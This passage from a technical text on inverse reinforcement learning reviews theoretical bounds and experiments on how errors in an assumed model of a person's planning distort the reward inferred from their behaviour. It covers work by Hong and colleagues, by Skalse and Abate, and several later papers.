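The grid-walking study compared only two models and a mixture of them. Hong and colleagues ask more generally how the error in the inferred reward shrinks as the model of the person improves. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real policy and the assumed one.

Hong and colleagues' negative result concerns tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any set of recorded actions, they can construct a hypothetical person who differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model in every state, but whose inferred reward has a squared error of more than half the largest possible. The construction changes the probabilities only at the exact actions recorded. For example, a driver would have to be far more likely to turn the wheel by 3.217 degrees than by 3.218. They consider such people unlikely.

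Their positive result rules them out by assuming that the log probability of every action is strongly concave in the reward parameters $\theta$, which means that it curves downwards by at least some amount $c$. The expected squared error of the inferred parameters $\tilde\theta$ then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{real policy} \,\|\, \text{assumed policy})\big]$$

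where $\theta^*$ is the reward inferred with the correct model.

The guarantee can be weak in practice. For a Boltzmann choice between two options with $\beta = 1$, the curvature is $P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the probability of choosing one of them. The curvature is 0.25 when the options have equal rewards, but 0.0066 when one option's reward is higher by 5. With a divergence of 0.01, the bound allows an error of 0.28 in the first case and 1.7 in the second. The constant $c$ also has to hold for every reward the modeller considers, so a wide range of candidate rewards makes the guarantee weaker.

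Hong and colleagues derive even looser bounds for people with false beliefs or steep discounting. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 0.01 in the believed dynamics allows a divergence of up to 8. A policy with four actions can diverge from uniform guessing by at most $\ln 4 = 1.39$, so a bound of 8 is no real restriction.

The experiments were more encouraging than these bounds, because in each case the error in the inferred reward increased with the divergence, without sudden jumps. In three simulated grids, only the value of the goal was unknown, and the simulated person either underestimated the chance of slipping or discounted future rewards too steeply. In a simulated Lunar Lander game, the position of the landing pad was unknown, and the pilot either misjudged the engines or was still learning to fly.

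For the human test, Hong and colleagues pooled flights by ten people in a version of the same game and trained a behaviour-cloning policy to imitate them. This policy tended to crash before it had moved far enough sideways to reach an off-centre pad. A modeller who assumed expert flying could therefore infer that the pad was closer to the middle than it was. The error in the inferred position shrank as the researchers mixed a larger share of the cloned policy into a near-optimal model of the pilot.

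This is weaker support for better human models than it seems. The cloned policy also defined the behaviour that the model had to explain, so at a share of 100% the model was correct by construction. Researchers usually improve a model by adding a mechanism, such as teaching, and can't mix in the true policy. The reward also had only one unknown, a position, so it could absorb little of the planner's error. The test shows that inference improved steadily along one path towards the correct model, but not that any model with better predictions will infer a better reward.

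### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic than Hong and colleagues. They object that the positive result assumes a single best-fitting reward, which real problems seldom have, and that nobody knows how often the concavity assumption holds. They also reject squared distance as a measure.

Two hypothetical errors of about one percentage point show that the seriousness of an error in the inferred reward depends on how it is measured. Suppose a driver takes the better of two routes 50.5% of the time, but the modeller's planner is slightly wrong, so the modeller infers the reward that a correct model would infer from 49.5%. With $\beta = 1$, the inferred difference in reward between the routes changes from 0.02 to −0.02. The squared error is tiny, but the routes are ranked in the wrong order and the STARC distance is 1, the maximum. If the driver instead takes the better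 route 99.9% of the time and the modeller infers the reward that a correct model would infer from 99%, the inferred difference falls from 6.9 to 4.6. The squared error is large, but the ranking is still correct and the STARC distance is 0.

Neither measure captures what a passenger would care about. Acting on the reversed order loses only 0.02 per trip, even though that is the most the choice could lose.

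In their basic theorem on misspecification, two rewards can count as equivalent if they put all policies in the same order, or by any other chosen standard. An assumed planner is safe exactly when, for every reward the person might have, the person behaves as the assumed planner would with an equivalent reward. Assuming the wrong $\beta$ is harmless under the policy-order standard, because it only rescales the inferred reward, and rescaling preserves the order of all policies.

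The driver who believes that the side street leads to junction C fails this test. This driver behaves like a well-informed planner who gives the street a reward of −5 instead of −2, and the best route differs between the two rewards. The gym example also fails the test, because the modeller who ignored non-exponential discounting inferred that exercise was not worthwhile.

In their 2024 work, Skalse and Abate replace this yes-or-no standard with a maximum allowed distance between the inferred reward and the true one. The results are exact, but they describe worst cases and assume unlimited data, often with few restrictions on the reward. They show which errors a modeller can't safely ignore, but not how wrong the reward will be for a typical person. Skalse and Abate (2024) bring these results together in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and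 argue that more accurate planners can reduce misspecification but never eliminate it, except perhaps in very narrow settings.

The theoretical paper *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a maximum-entropy method still returns a well-defined reward when people don't follow its model, but this may not be their true reward. A modeller therefore can't tell from a well-defined result that the model is wrong.

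*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms that a wrong noise setting only rescales the reward, within the limits the method allows. It adds that the person's behaviour then falls short of the best possible value under the assumed model by an amount that grows with the square of the mismatch. At junction A, if the modeller assumes $\beta = 1$ and includes the bonus for randomness in the value, the shortfall is about 0.001 for a driver with a true $\beta$ of 1.1 and about 0.004 for one with a true $\beta$ of 1.2.

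People who are still learning a task pose a different problem, because their planner changes as they learn. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) simulates a learner who chooses among four options 2,000 times, and infers the rewards while assuming the wrong initial uncertainty about one of them. The errors were largest at first and generally shrank with experience. In separate tests, assuming the wrong distribution for the learner's noise also caused errors, even though the modeller knew the exact probability of every choice.
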